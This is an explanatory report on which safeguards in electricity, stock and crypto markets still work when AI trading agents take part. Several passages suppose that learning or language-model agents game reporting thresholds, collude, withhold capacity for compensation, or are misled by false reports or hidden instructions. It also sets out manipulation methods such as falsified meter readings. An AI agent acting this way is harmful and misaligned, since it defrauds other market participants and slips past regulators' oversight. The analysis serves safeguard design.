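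Every offer the operator receives in this example is valid, and the software applies the rules correctly. The low offer may reduce the market price, but customers pay for the top-up through a separate charge, so someone who watched only prices would miss most of the harm. A bidding agent that learned from its profits could find this kind of gap in the rules by trial and error.

### A lender that trusted the market price

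Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on automated rules. Customers could borrow other people's deposits against their own holdings. The software valued those holdings using an oracle, a data feed that reports prices from other exchanges.

In October 2022, a trader named Avraham Eisenberg traded between two of his own accounts on Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency exchange, so that one held a large bet that the exchange's token, MNGO, would rise. He then bought the token on the exchanges whose prices Mango's software used to value it. So little of it traded there that his purchases raised the price more than tenfold in under an hour. The software counted the unrealized profit on his bet as collateral, which let him withdraw about $110 million of cryptocurrency. The token's price soon collapsed.

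This was profitable because the software valued a bet by multiplying the latest price by the quantity, then lent against the result. If someone bets on 100 million tokens at 4 cents each and the price rises to 50 cents, the paper profit is $46 million, even though nobody could sell 100 million tokens at that price because almost no one is buying.

The oracle reported the prices of real trades, and using several exchanges did not help because one person could afford to move prices on all of them. Comparing sources protects an agent only if an attacker would struggle to influence them all at once. The size of the loan also had little to do with how many tokens the market could absorb. A battery's agent that acts on a published electricity price is also vulnerable if that price is easy to move, though the battery's capacity limits its losses.

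A jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024. In May 2025, the judge overturned two of the three convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third charge, wire fraud, because the evidence did not show that he had made a false statement to Mango. Fraud law is better suited to prosecuting someone who lies to a person than someone who creates a price that a program misinterprets.

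### Where AI agents trade in 2026

None of these cases involved a language-model agent. Such agents now trade real money, mostly for individual investors. Besides Robinhood, brokers that let customers connect agents include Interactive Brokers and Public.com, according to Wang and Saxena. Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* adds Webull and Moomoo. Moomoo's American chief executive expects agents to carry out about 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year. This forecast covers only Moomoo, which has a commercial interest in promoting agent trading.

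Customers use these agents in ways that resemble the set-ups in the experiments. An agent could watch the president's social media posts for trading signals, which would expose it to a hoax like the one in 2013. One customer's agent searches for large, aggressive trades in options, which give the holder a right to buy or sell at a fixed price, and copies them to profit if the price keeps moving. Someone who knew this could make a large trade to attract the agent and then sell to it, as the speculators did in the simulation by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. Robinhood keeps its customers' agents in a separate account, which limits what a misled agent can spend. It also notifies the customer of every trade, but the notification may arrive too late to stop the trade.

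Prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections, may have a larger share of automated traders. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience, cites an estimate that AI agents run more than 30% of the accounts on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets. The estimate is third-hand, counts accounts rather than money, and may also include simple programs without a language model. His platform takes in news, Reddit and Twitter and runs all day without supervision. He points out that regulators' surveys of banks would never find it.

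Large financial firms are more cautious. They use language models to read news and draft memos, but according to Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, they still want a person involved when real money is at stake. Professional traders interviewed in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cite the risk of agents going rogue and the value of personal relationships. The Bank of England's financial stability committee concluded in April 2026 that financial firms were not yet using such AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could increase quickly. However, a person who approves each trade could still act on a model's summary of a false report.

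Bloomberg also describes a contest that is relevant to whether agents would all make the same mistake. Eight leading models each received $10,000 to trade American technology stocks for two weeks, in four versions of the contest. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of their money. Given the same instructions, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418. Some tended to bet on rising prices, while others were willing to bet on falling ones.

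This weakens the argument that a single false post would make every agent trade in the same direction. But the contest did not test false reports, and a report of a chief executive's arrest leaves less room for different interpretations than two weeks of ordinary news. Thousands of customers using the same model could still react the same way.

Automated trading is common in electricity markets, but the available figures do not separate AI from other software. *Market Manipulation in Stock and Power Markets* (Hao, Vand and colleagues, 2023) cites figures for the intraday market of Nord Pool, a power exchange that serves the Nordic countries and several others. Companies use this market to adjust their positions shortly before delivery. Trades that arrived through a direct software connection rose from 13% of the total in July 2018 to 52% of the volume a year later. AI agents could have traded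 through such a connection, but the figures do not show whether any did, and many of the programs may have followed fixed rules.

### What is missing from the record

These cases show that a false report can move the prices of hundreds of companies when automated traders join in, that a faulty record can make a program trade without limit, and that an automated lender can accept a manipulated price. None of them involves falsified grid measurements that moved a wholesale electricity price, or a language-model agent that moved a market price because someone deceived it. Alsharif describes confirmed attacks on energy markets as rare. Wang and Saxena, writing about AI agents in 2026, use the 2013 AP hoax as their main real example.

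A lack of confirmed cases can mean that nobody has carried out an attack or that nobody has recognised one. If investigators have a chance p of confirming any one attack, independently of the others, the chance that they confirm none out of n attacks is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A record with no confirmed attacks is good evidence against frequent attacks but weak evidence against a few that are hard to detect. If there had been 20 attacks, each with a 50% chance of being confirmed, the probability of confirming none would be about one in a million. If each had only a 5% chance, the probability would be 36%. With 100 attacks, it would fall to 0.6% even at the 5% rate.

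Some market distortions are much easier to detect than others. AP knew within minutes that it had not written the tweet, and Knight could see its own losses. Spoofing takes longer to prove. According to the CFTC, Sarao used his layering program on more than 400 trading days before his arrest in 2015, even though he was trading in one of the world's busiest futures markets and every order was recorded.

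Falsified meter readings that pass the bad-data test could be even harder to recognise. The prices they produce look like those caused by ordinary congestion, and the operator's $300 shortfall in the two-node example would be easy to overlook among other small ones. An attack that made a line look full for days would be riskier for the attacker, because engineers would have time to compare the line's readings with other measurements.

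If a false post leads a language-model agent to make a trade, the post may still be online and the broker has a record of the trade. But perhaps only the agent's owner can show that the post led to the trade, and only with a record of what the agent read. There has also been little time for a case to emerge. Moomoo introduced agent trading in April 2026, and the authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao over the flash crash.

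## Which electricity-market safeguards still work with AI agents

When a price looks suspicious, electricity operators' rules let them reject a meter reading, replace an offer, take back a profit or recalculate the price. They can do this without waiting for a prosecution or proving that anyone meant to manipulate the market. This is useful with AI agents, because an agent may learn a harmful strategy by trial and error without any person intending it.

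Four questions help to judge a safeguard: what it acts on, whether it requires proof of intent, whether it relies on data that an attacker may have corrupted, and whether it works as fast as the agents do. None of the safeguards in the table requires proof of intent. The last column shows what happens in the two-node grid when false meter readings make the 120 MW line look full. The false readings raise the real-time price at node 2 from $20 to $50 and earn a trader with 10 MW of virtual demand $300 an hour.

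| Safeguard | Acts on | Relies on data that may be false? | Works at machine speed? | Effect on the false $50 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected meters | Data | Only on the unprotected meters | Yes | Prevents it, if the operator protects the right meter |
| Caps on offers | Offers | No | Yes | None |
| Market-power tests | Offers | Yes | Yes | None |
| Limits on virtual bids | Bids | No | Yes | Leaves the price alone but reduces the trader's gain |
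| PJM's forfeiture rule | Profit | Partly | No, it acts through later bills | None |
| Price correction | Price | Yes, until someone finds the error | No, it takes days | Reverses it, if someone finds the false data |
| Administered prices | Price | Yes, on past prices | Yes, once triggered | None |
| Market suspension | Price | Partly | No, people decide | Could replace it, but $50 would not prompt a suspension |

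### Protected meters

An operator can protect a meter with secure hardware and message authentication. Protecting every meter would be slow and expensive, but in the two-node grid it is enough to protect either the meter at plant 1 or the one on the line. The attacker has to raise both readings together to make the line look full and still pass the bad-data test. Protecting only the meter at plant 2 would not stop the attack, because the attacker does not need to change its reading.

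Liu and colleagues, who studied a plant owner that falsifies demand readings to sell more power, also developed a way to choose which meters to protect on larger grids. Their program finds the owner's most profitable attack and tests the effect of protecting each meter that the attack uses. It protects the meter that cuts the owner's gain the most, then repeats the process until no attack is profitable.

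Tests of the method used a 14-node grid with 56 meters and a 30-node grid with 108. When every line had plenty of spare capacity, protecting only the meter that records the corrupt plant's output removed the owner's whole gain on both grids, because the owner has to falsify that meter to hide power the plant sold but did not produce. When one line had a tighter limit, the owner could still profit by moving reported demand between nodes. Stopping that took three protected meters on the smaller grid and two on the larger one.

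These numbers are encouraging, but they hold only if the operator knows which owner is corrupt. An operator that trusted nobody would have to protect every plant's output meter from the people who run the plant. The study also holds the price fixed and leaves out virtual bids, so it does not show how many meters an operator would have to protect to stop a trader who profits from false congestion.

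Protecting meters works equally well whether a person or an AI agent uses the readings, and it does not have to slow the market. It does not protect an agent's other inputs, such as weather forecasts and news, or the line limits stored in the operator's data.

### Caps on offers

Operators under FERC's authority generally cap offers at $1,000 per MWh, unless the plant's owner can document higher costs. The cap needs no meter data and takes effect at once. It would block a $5,000 offer from a bidding agent that had read a false fuel price. It would not prevent the false $50 price in the two-node grid, and a cap low enough to do so would also keep plant 2 from covering its costs on days when the line really is full.

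A lower price cap may still help against agents that learn to overcharge. *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) simulated the British market of 2018, with 60 companies and 1,085 plants. One company, or a group acting as one, learned by trial and error what price to offer, while the others offered power at cost. The table shows the average price per MWh under two caps.

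| Capacity of the learning bidder | £600 cap | £150 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 30,000 MW | £70–100 | £60–80 |
| Above about 30,000 MW | £170–220 | £60–80 |

Under the £150 cap, which was about twice the average price in 2018, even a group with about half of the country's capacity could not raise prices much. In another test with the largest group, the average price began to climb noticeably once the cap passed £190.

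The simulation leaves out two ways around a cap. It has no line limits, so no plant can gain power over a small area as plant 2 does when the line is full. The learning bidder also could not hold back capacity, an option Kell and colleagues leave to future work. A company that cannot charge more than £150 for its cheap plants might switch some off so that more expensive plants set the price. The program rewarded the bidder according to the average market price instead of its own profit, so the bidder may not have behaved as a real company would.

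Only one bidder learned in each run. When that bidder was a group of companies, they shared one strategy, which is roughly what might happen if several companies bought the same bidding agent. The results are weaker evidence about separate agents that learn to collude with one another.

Low price caps limit the high prices that, when power is scarce, pay for plants that run only a few hours a year and encourage factories to use less. A cap also has to keep up with fuel costs. In 2022, expensive gas kept British wholesale prices above £150 per MWh for much of the year, so a fixed cap at that level would have forced many gas plants to sell at a loss or shut down.

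Language-model agents raise another concern, because they can read the price cap and may use it as a guide to what to charge. In Lee and Park's simulated market, one model raised its price towards the middle of the range it was allowed to charge. Kell's bidder learned only from rewards, and its average price stayed well below the cap. An operator that expects language models to bid should test whether the cap influences their prices in this way.

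### Tests for market power

Unlike a cap, which applies to everyone, a market-power test lowers offers only from suppliers that face too little competition. PJM uses the three-pivotal-supplier test when a line is full. PJM works out how much extra power it needs on the far side of the line and which suppliers could provide it. For each supplier, it checks whether it could meet that need without that supplier and the two largest others.

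Suppose the operator needs 65 MW and five suppliers can provide 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20 MW. Without the two largest and the 20 MW supplier, 70 MW remain, so the 20 MW supplier passes. Without the two largest and the 30 MW supplier, only 60 MW remain, so the 30 MW supplier fails. The three larger suppliers also fail. If a failing supplier has offered power well above cost, the software replaces its offer with one based on cost.

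The operators in New England and New York use a conduct test that compares the offer itself with a reference level, an estimate of what the plant would offer under competition. If the offer is too far above that level, an impact test calculates the market price twice, once with the actual offer and once with the reference level. The operator replaces the offer only if the two prices differ enough.

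Both kinds of test leave the false price in the two-node grid unchanged, because they are designed to catch offers that overstate a plant's cost, and every plant in this attack offers at its true cost. Once the line looks full, plant 2 is the only supplier that can serve another megawatt at node 2, so it fails PJM's test. The operator then replaces the plant's $50 offer with the plant's cost, which is also $50. The conduct test would accept the offer without changing it.

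The tests are more useful when the AI agents themselves distort the price. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou needed several experiments to tell whether their simulated plants were colluding or simply had market power, but an operator can replace high offers with cost-based ones without knowing which it is. Their grid had only four plants, so removing three would leave one, and most offers behind a full line would probably fail PJM's test. However, PJM runs the test only when a line is full, so the test would not catch agents that collude on an uncongested grid.

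An agent can also learn the threshold at which a test applies. Suppose plant 2 has a reference level of $50 and both the conduct and impact tests allow an increase of up to $25. An agent that tries different offers would find that $76 earns it nothing extra, while $74 passes both tests and raises the price by $24 whenever the line is full. If the operator based the next reference level on the plant's own recent offers, that level would gradually rise to $74, and the agent could then offer $98. Operators reduce this risk by using only past offers from competitive periods or the plant's estimated costs.

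Cost estimates need protection as well. If the operator took gas prices from a single outside source and someone falsified them, the software would replace an honest offer with one that was too high or too low. Within minutes, it would do this for every plant that failed the test.

The most recent evidence on how well PJM limits market power is its independent monitor's *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), which found that the results of the energy market were competitive in 2025 but those of the auctions for future capacity were not. The average real-time energy price rose 50.4%, from $33.74 to $50.73 per MWh. Of the $16.99 increase, the monitor attributes $9.94 to fuel and other consumables, $2.64 to penalty prices that the software can apply when it cannot keep a line within its limit, and only $1.20 to market power.

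A competitive result does not rule out false congestion, because false congestion would be tiny compared with the whole market. PJM's customers used an average of 92,568 MWh an hour in 2025, worth about $4.7 million at the average price. The trader's $300 an hour would be less than 0.01% of that.

Monitoring Analytics also reports that PJM's approved improvements to its process for limiting market power cannot work until PJM upgrades the software that schedules and dispatches its plants. The upgrade is years late and has no firm date. Bidding agents can change their strategy much faster than PJM can upgrade its software. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), a presentation of its findings, also notes that the monitor cannot punish anyone itself because enforcement belongs to FERC.

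### Limits on virtual bids

An operator can limit the size of virtual bids or the nodes where traders may place them. If the limit at node 2 were 5 MW, the trader in the two-node attack would gain $150 an hour instead of $300, although the false price would be the same.

The limit would also restrict honest traders. Suppose a trader correctly expects the line's capacity to fall to 80 MW tomorrow. Traders would have to add more than 20 MW of virtual demand to raise the day-ahead price at node 2 and so get plant 2 ready in time. One well-informed trader could do this if there were no limit, but a 5 MW limit would mean at least five were needed.

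### Taking back the profit

PJM also has a rule that targets profits from financial transmission rights, which are contracts that pay the difference in day-ahead congestion prices between two nodes. Companies buy them to protect themselves against congestion costs. A trader who holds one has a reason to create congestion and can use virtual bids to do it.

Suppose a trader in the two-node grid paid $100 an hour for a right to 50 MW from node 1 to node 2. True demand is 100 MW and the line can carry 120 MW, so the right should pay nothing. The trader offers 25 MW of virtual supply at node 1 and bids for 25 MW of virtual demand at node 2. The day-ahead market then has to send 125 MW to node 2, so the line fills and the price there rises to $50. The right pays $1,500 an hour. In real time the price at node 2 is $20, so the trader loses $750 on the virtual bids but is still $650 ahead after paying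 for the right.

PJM has had a rule against this since 2000. FERC's *Order on Remand* (2024) sets out the three conditions of the current version, all of which the trader in the example meets:

| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| The trader's virtual bids add a flow of more than 10% of the full line's limit | 25 MW, where 10% is 12 MW |
| The price difference is larger in the day-ahead market than in real time | $30 against $0 |
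| The flow is in the direction that makes the right more valuable | From node 1 to node 2 |

The trader forfeits the value that the full line added to the right, up to that hour's profit on the right. In this case, it loses the $1,400 profit and still bears the $750 loss on its virtual bids.

None of the conditions for forfeiture involves intent. FERC can also charge a trader with manipulation for using virtual bids intended to benefit transmission rights, but forfeiture applies without such a charge. Forfeiture would therefore work just as well on an agent that discovered the scheme by trial and error.

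XO Energy, a trading company, argued that the rule should apply only when a trader gains more on its rights than it loses on its virtual bids. FERC rejected this in 2022, and again in 2024 after a court asked for a better explanation. If the trader in the example held a right to only 20 MW, it would earn $600 from the right and lose money overall, but the false congestion would still raise the other buyers' day-ahead bill by $3,000 an hour.

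A rule without an intent test can also penalise honest traders. An earlier version of PJM's forfeiture rule took a trader's whole profit on a financial transmission right if the trader's virtual bids had raised the right's value by as little as one cent. FERC rejected that version in 2021 because it penalised too much legitimate trading. PJM's *FTR Forfeiture Rule Compliance Filing* (2021) compared it with the current version using a year of trades. The old rule took $5.5 million from 74 companies, and the new one would have taken $0.3 million from 61. The comparison doesn't measure how much manipulation either version prevents.

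A learning agent could learn to keep its bids just below the fixed threshold. Suppose demand is 110 MW, so only 10 MW of the line is free. Virtual bids of 11 MW would fill it while staying below the 12 MW threshold. The trader would lose $330 on those bids, collect $1,500 on the transmission right and forfeit nothing. PJM has said it could publish the expected line limits before bidding closes, so that honest traders can avoid accidentally crossing the threshold. The same information would help an agent stay just below it.

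PJM counts all the virtual bids of companies with a common owner together, so a company could not avoid the threshold by dividing its bids among several agents. However, three unrelated traders could each add 10 MW and stay below the threshold while adding 30 MW in total, and if they used the same software, they could do this without planning it.

The rule also works slowly. Its current version took effect on February 1, 2022, but PJM did not start billing under it until the end of April, according to *FERC Order on FTR Forfeiture Rule Compliance Filing* (DiSciullo, 2022). A delay of weeks matters little for recovering the money, but it could matter if a learning agent's owner trains it on daily trading profits that leave out the forfeitures. The agent would then keep repeating a strategy that loses money once forfeitures are counted.

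### Why the rule misses the false line

PJM's rule would not catch the trader who profits from false meter readings. The rule takes profits only from transmission rights, which that trader may not hold. Even if the trader held one, the trade would not meet the rule's second condition, because the price difference is $0 in the day-ahead market and $30 in real time. Esmalifalak and colleagues suggest that an attacker who creates false real-time congestion could also profit from a transmission right. In PJM, though, a transmission right's payment depends on day-ahead prices, which false meter readings do not directly change.

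The trader would look helpful because it bought power at node 2 before the price rose there, as a trader who had predicted real congestion would.

An operator could write a broader rule that delays payment on virtual bids when the profit comes from unusual congestion that only one set of readings supports. The operator would hold the trader's $300 while engineers checked the line's readings against other evidence, such as plant 1's instructions. Honest traders who had predicted a real fault would be paid later. The operator would not need to prove intent, but it would need evidence that the attacker had not also changed.

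### Correcting prices afterwards

When an operator discovers that a price was wrong, it can recalculate the price with better data and correct the bills, even if it doesn't know who changed the readings or why. Operators usually have only days to do this before prices become final. In the two-node grid, the corrected real-time price would be $20, and the trader would sell its 10 MW for what it paid.

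To correct a price, the market operator has to know that the readings behind it were false, and it has no reason to check readings designed to pass the bad-data test. Price correction therefore works best with an independent source of data. An operator that keeps the original readings, plant instructions and breaker signals for every interval can at least recalculate prices if a problem emerges later.

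Correction also cannot undo what agents did in response to the false price. Suppose an agent discharged 10 MWh from a battery at node 2 because the price was shown as $50 per MWh. The battery's owner expected $500 but receives $200 after the correction. If the evening price is $40 per MWh, the owner could have sold the same energy then for $400, so the false price has cost the owner $200. The more batteries and factories let agents respond to prices within minutes, the more of these losses will remain after a correction.

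Those responses also make the true price harder to calculate. If batteries at node 2 supply 20 MW in response to the false price, the accurate readings for that hour show only 80 MW arriving over the line. The operator can use those readings to calculate a price for the grid as it actually ran, but to find what the price would have been without the attack, it has to estimate what the batteries would otherwise have done.

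### Administered prices and suspension: Australia in 2022

Some operators stop using the normal market price when prices have been extreme for too long. Australia's national electricity market did this in June 2022. Its rules add up the five-minute prices in each region over seven days. If the total passes a threshold, which was then A$1,359,100, a price cap of A$300 per MWh takes effect. A region would reach that threshold if its price averaged about A$674 per MWh for the whole week, or if it stayed at the normal maximum of A$15,100 for seven and a half hours.

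Coal plants were out of service that month, and coal and gas were expensive. Prices passed the threshold in Queensland and then in three other states. The A$300 cap was below the fuel costs of some plants, and their owners withdrew capacity from the market. The operator had to order plants to run to avoid power cuts. On June 15 it suspended the market in all five regions, saying it could no longer run the market normally while keeping the supply secure. The suspension ended on June 24.

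These events show what can happen when a safeguard sets a price below cost, although neither false data nor AI agents caused them. The cap limited what buyers paid per megawatt-hour but also removed generators' reason to produce. Plants that the operator orders to run can claim compensation, so a bidding agent that learned from profits could learn to withdraw a plant and wait for the order if the compensation was higher than the capped price.

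An administered price cap would not help in the two-node grid, because a false price of $50 could continue for weeks without coming near the emergency threshold that triggers the cap. An attacker who pushed prices to the maximum for several hours would trigger the cap, which would limit further gains from the attack but could also drive plants out of the market.

Suspension is more useful when an operator knows its data are false but cannot tell which readings to trust. During a suspension, the Australian operator can set prices from a schedule based on average prices over the previous four weeks, so false readings no longer affect the current price, though earlier ones could have affected the average. If false congestion had raised the price at node 2 to $50 in a quarter of the hours used for the schedule, the scheduled price would be $27.50 instead of $20.

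People decide when to suspend a market, and they need a good reason because a suspension affects every participant. A suspension would also achieve the goal of an attacker who wanted disruption rather than profit.

### Stocks, cryptocurrency and online shops

Protected data is a weaker safeguard in markets for shares, cryptocurrencies or shoes, because no physical law links orders in those markets the way physical laws link electricity meter readings.

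Cost-based tests don't transfer well to stock markets or online shops either. A grid operator can use a power plant's fuel costs to calculate a replacement for a high offer, but a share has no production cost. An online shop knows what it pays for its goods, and in Lee and Park's experiment a rule against selling below cost prevented large losses. But shops set their own prices, and no operator can see every seller's costs and replace a price before customers see it.

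The forfeiture rule is the most promising of these safeguards for other markets. In the earlier benchmark example, a trader loses $600 by overpaying for shares and gains $10,000 on a contract linked to their price. A similar rule could take back the $10,000 if the trader's purchases were large, moved the benchmark in the profitable direction, and were soon followed by a fall in the price. The last condition would serve the same purpose as PJM's comparison between day-ahead and real-time prices. It would spare most traders who bought because of real news, since the price would then tend to stay up.

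Such a rule needs someone who can see both positions. PJM can see them because it runs the markets for both virtual bids and transmission rights, and it knows which companies share an owner. In stock markets, a single exchange may not have that view, since a share may trade on several exchanges while the contract linked to it is a private agreement with a bank. Hao and colleagues also cite a definition of stock manipulation as intentional conduct, but one for power markets that refers only to profiting by changing prices. Regulators might therefore need new rules before they could take a stock trader's profits without proving intent.

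Taking back profits also works only while the money is within reach. PJM can recover a forfeited profit through a later bill, but Avraham Eisenberg had already withdrawn his loan from Mango Markets when the price of its token collapsed. A cryptocurrency lender could get protection similar to PJM's by delaying large withdrawals after a sudden price rise, and by lending no more against a token than the token's market could absorb. Neither measure would require the lender to know who moved the price, or whether it was a person or an AI agent.

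## Which rules for algorithmic trading still work with AI agents

An electricity operator can replace a power plant's offer with one based on cost, but a stock exchange has no equivalent for a share order. Securities regulators instead limit what a trading program may send to the exchange and require its owner to test it, monitor it and be able to stop it. Most of these rules deal with software that malfunctions, but an agent that is misled by a false report may be working as its owner intended.

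Suppose a trading firm lets an agent hold up to $1.1 million of shares. A false takeover report raises a company's share price from $10 to $11, and the agent buys 100,000 shares at $11. The company denies the report, the price returns to $10, and the trading firm has lost $100,000. The order came from an authorised account, at the market price, and within the agent's limit.

### Limits on orders

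The SEC's 2010 market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker's systems must check each order before it reaches the exchange. They must block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and reject duplicates and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake.

None of these checks would stop the purchase in the example, but a limit half as large would halve the loss. That limit would still restrict only the firm's exposure at any one time, so an agent that sells its shares at a loss and acts on another false report in the afternoon could lose nearly as much again. The firm would also need a daily loss limit to cap the total.

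The market access rule is more useful when the false information is about the agent's own account. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, an agent kept selling because its records listed shares it had already sold. The rule generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control over its risk checks, so a broker that checked orders against its own records would eventually have blocked the sales, whatever the agent's records showed. Even an agent that could change its owner's settings could not raise the broker's limit.

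However, the limit must be connected to a control that blocks orders. Knight Capital, the subject of the SEC's first case under the rule, had a $2 million limit on the account that collected its stray trades, but no automatic control enforced it.

Each limit also applies to only one customer or broker. If the agents of 500 customers at different brokers each spend $16,000 on the same stock, they add $8 million of demand without breaking any limit.

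### Testing, monitoring and the kill function

RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU securities law MiFID II, has applied to investment firms since January 2018. Much like the American rule, it requires limits on the price, value and number of orders. It also requires firms to test an algorithm before they first use it and before any substantial update, to make sure that it does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading.

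Once a year, a firm must test its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This shows whether the software can cope with a busy day, but not whether the agent would be misled by a false headline.

Tests on past news have a similar gap. If an agent reads 1,000 old headlines without making a bad trade, its owner can be fairly confident that it mishandles fewer than about 0.3% of headlines like those. That estimate does not cover an attacker's headline, because the attacker can try hundreds of versions on a similar model and post the one that works best. In one of Wang and Saxena's tests, a change of wording cut an attack's success rate from 100% to zero, so a firm that tested only the milder wording would have approved a vulnerable agent.

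Firms can improve their tests by writing new attacks each time and not labelling them as attacks. They also need to know when the model has changed. RTS 6 makes a firm fully responsible for software it buys from others, but a firm that rents a language model may not notice an update that calls for a new test.

RTS 6 requires the trader in charge and a separate risk-control team to monitor the algorithm while it trades, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any exchange.

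An ordinary purchase of $1.1 million would probably not set off an alert. The kill function cancels only what has not yet traded, so it helps only if someone doubts the report before the agent has finished buying. If the agent splits its purchase into ten equal orders and a trader stops it after the third, the firm owns 30,000 shares and loses $30,000 instead of $100,000.

RTS 6 places these duties on investment firms, so it does not require a private investor who connects an agent to a broker to test the agent.

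### Algorithmic energy traders

An amendment that took effect in May 2024 added similar duties to REMIT, the EU's law against manipulation of wholesale electricity and gas markets. Article 5a of REMIT, still in force in 2026, covers companies whose programs determine order details such as timing, price or quantity with little or no human involvement. These companies must set trading limits, prevent erroneous orders, test and monitor their systems, and plan for failures.

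They must also notify their national regulator and ACER, the EU's energy regulation agency, that they trade this way. The national regulator can ask for a description of their strategies, limits, controls and tests. Article 5a is much less specific than RTS 6. For example, it does not set a time limit for alerts or specify how much traffic a system must withstand in a test.

Suppose an agent trades for a 10 MW battery. Power sells for €100 per MWh in the afternoon, but a false forecast of a windless evening leads the agent to expect €150 later, so it holds back 10 MWh. The evening turns out windy, and the agent sells at €60. The owner earns €400 less than if the agent had sold in the afternoon, even though the agent broke no trading limit. A regulator could ask for the agent's strategy and test results, but Article 5a does not specifically require the owner to check the forecast or keep a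 copy of it.

Article 5a also covers only programs that decide on orders. It does not cover the forecast that a grid operator uses to plan dispatch, although an error in that forecast can affect the whole market.

### Price bands and halts

Exchanges can also slow or stop trading for everyone. American exchanges block trades outside a price band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day, the band is 5% either way for shares above $3 in the large indexes, and 10% for most other shares above $3. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

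If the company in the takeover example belongs to a large index, buyers can at first pay no more than $10.50. A five-minute pause would then give the company time to deny the report, and an agent or its owner time to look for an official filing. But the pause helps only if someone uses it to deny or check the report. An agent that spends it reading more copies of the same rumour may become more confident that the rumour is true.

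The bands also don't stop slower price changes. They move with the average price, so a share that rose steadily by 4% every five minutes would be up 60% after an hour without ever reaching a 5% band.

A separate rule halts the whole US stock market for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The AP hoax of 2013 moved the index by less than 1%, too little to trigger these halts.

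The evidence on halts is mixed. During the 2010 flash crash, prices began to recover just after a five-second pause in E-mini futures trading. The pause may have given buyers time to return, but this is a single case, and the recovery has other possible explanations.

On August 24, 2015, by contrast, SEC researchers counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. So many pauses made it hard for traders to work out what some funds were worth, and gave those who might have corrected the prices a reason not to trade.

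China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, prices had fallen 7% within minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, which ended the trading day after about half an hour. Regulators dropped the system after four days. One explanation is that investors who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins. An AI agent that has learned from past halts could do this faster than those investors.

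### When many agents stop at once

Stopping the agents without halting the market can make prices fall further, because the agents' bids disappear while others can still sell. Suppose ten market-making agents each bid for 1,000 shares at $10.00 and at every cent below. A sale of 20,000 shares uses up the bids at two prices, and the last shares sell for $9.99. If nine of the agents switch off, the same sale uses up the bids at 20 prices, and the last shares sell for $9.81.

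Something like this happened in the flash crash. According to the joint SEC and CFTC report, many automated traders paused when prices moved sharply. Buy orders in the E-mini fell to less than 1% of that morning's level. Each firm may have been right to stop a program it no longer trusted, but the remaining sellers had almost no buyers.

Simulations suggest that the type of AI affects how often agents withdraw together. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. Investors that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund's investments were sound. Those based on language models never withdrew from a sound fund, but their decisions were unpredictable when the fund's condition was middling. Because the experiment tested fund withdrawals rather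 than market making, it is only indirect evidence of what trading agents would do in a crisis.

The Bank of England is considering an emergency stop for AI trading. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, deputy governor Sarah Breeden described research into safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches. These would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a collapse. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for a kill switch, according to *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026).

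A market-wide halt stops buying and selling at the same time, so nobody has to sell into an empty order book. A switch that turned off only AI agents would remove their bids while other traders kept selling. The exchange would also have to know which orders come from AI agents, including orders placed through an ordinary broker.

Either kind of stop would come late for the takeover rumour, because the authorities would need signs of a collapse before using it, and a false report about one company might not cause a collapse. A stop would be more useful if thousands of agents believed the same false report and kept selling.

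CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reported in April that the Bank's simulations would focus on herding that could make a sell-off worse. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Breeden said the partners want to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, and that the work can also explore whether an agent's goals could include public policy objectives.

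Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about trading agents for several years. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons, October 2025) reported his view that AI in financial markets did not yet threaten the whole system. He returned to the subject on November 11, 2026, in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

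The committee was warning about what agents could do. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee still considered their use in the most important financial functions limited that month. But it wanted safeguards to grow as firms gave agents more authority. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

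### Who meant to deceive?

In the takeover example, at least one person did wrong by inventing the report. American prosecutors usually have to show that such a person intended to deceive. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that private lawsuits under the main securities fraud rule require proof of that intent, though many lower courts also accept recklessness. FERC's ban on manipulating electricity markets covers only intentional or reckless conduct.

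A false news report fits these laws fairly well because it is a lie told to move a price. A hidden instruction to an agent is harder to classify because a command to buy is neither true nor false. Prosecutors might have to treat it as part of a fraudulent scheme or charge the attacker under computer-crime law. This matters because Avraham Eisenberg was acquitted of wire fraud for lack of a false statement.

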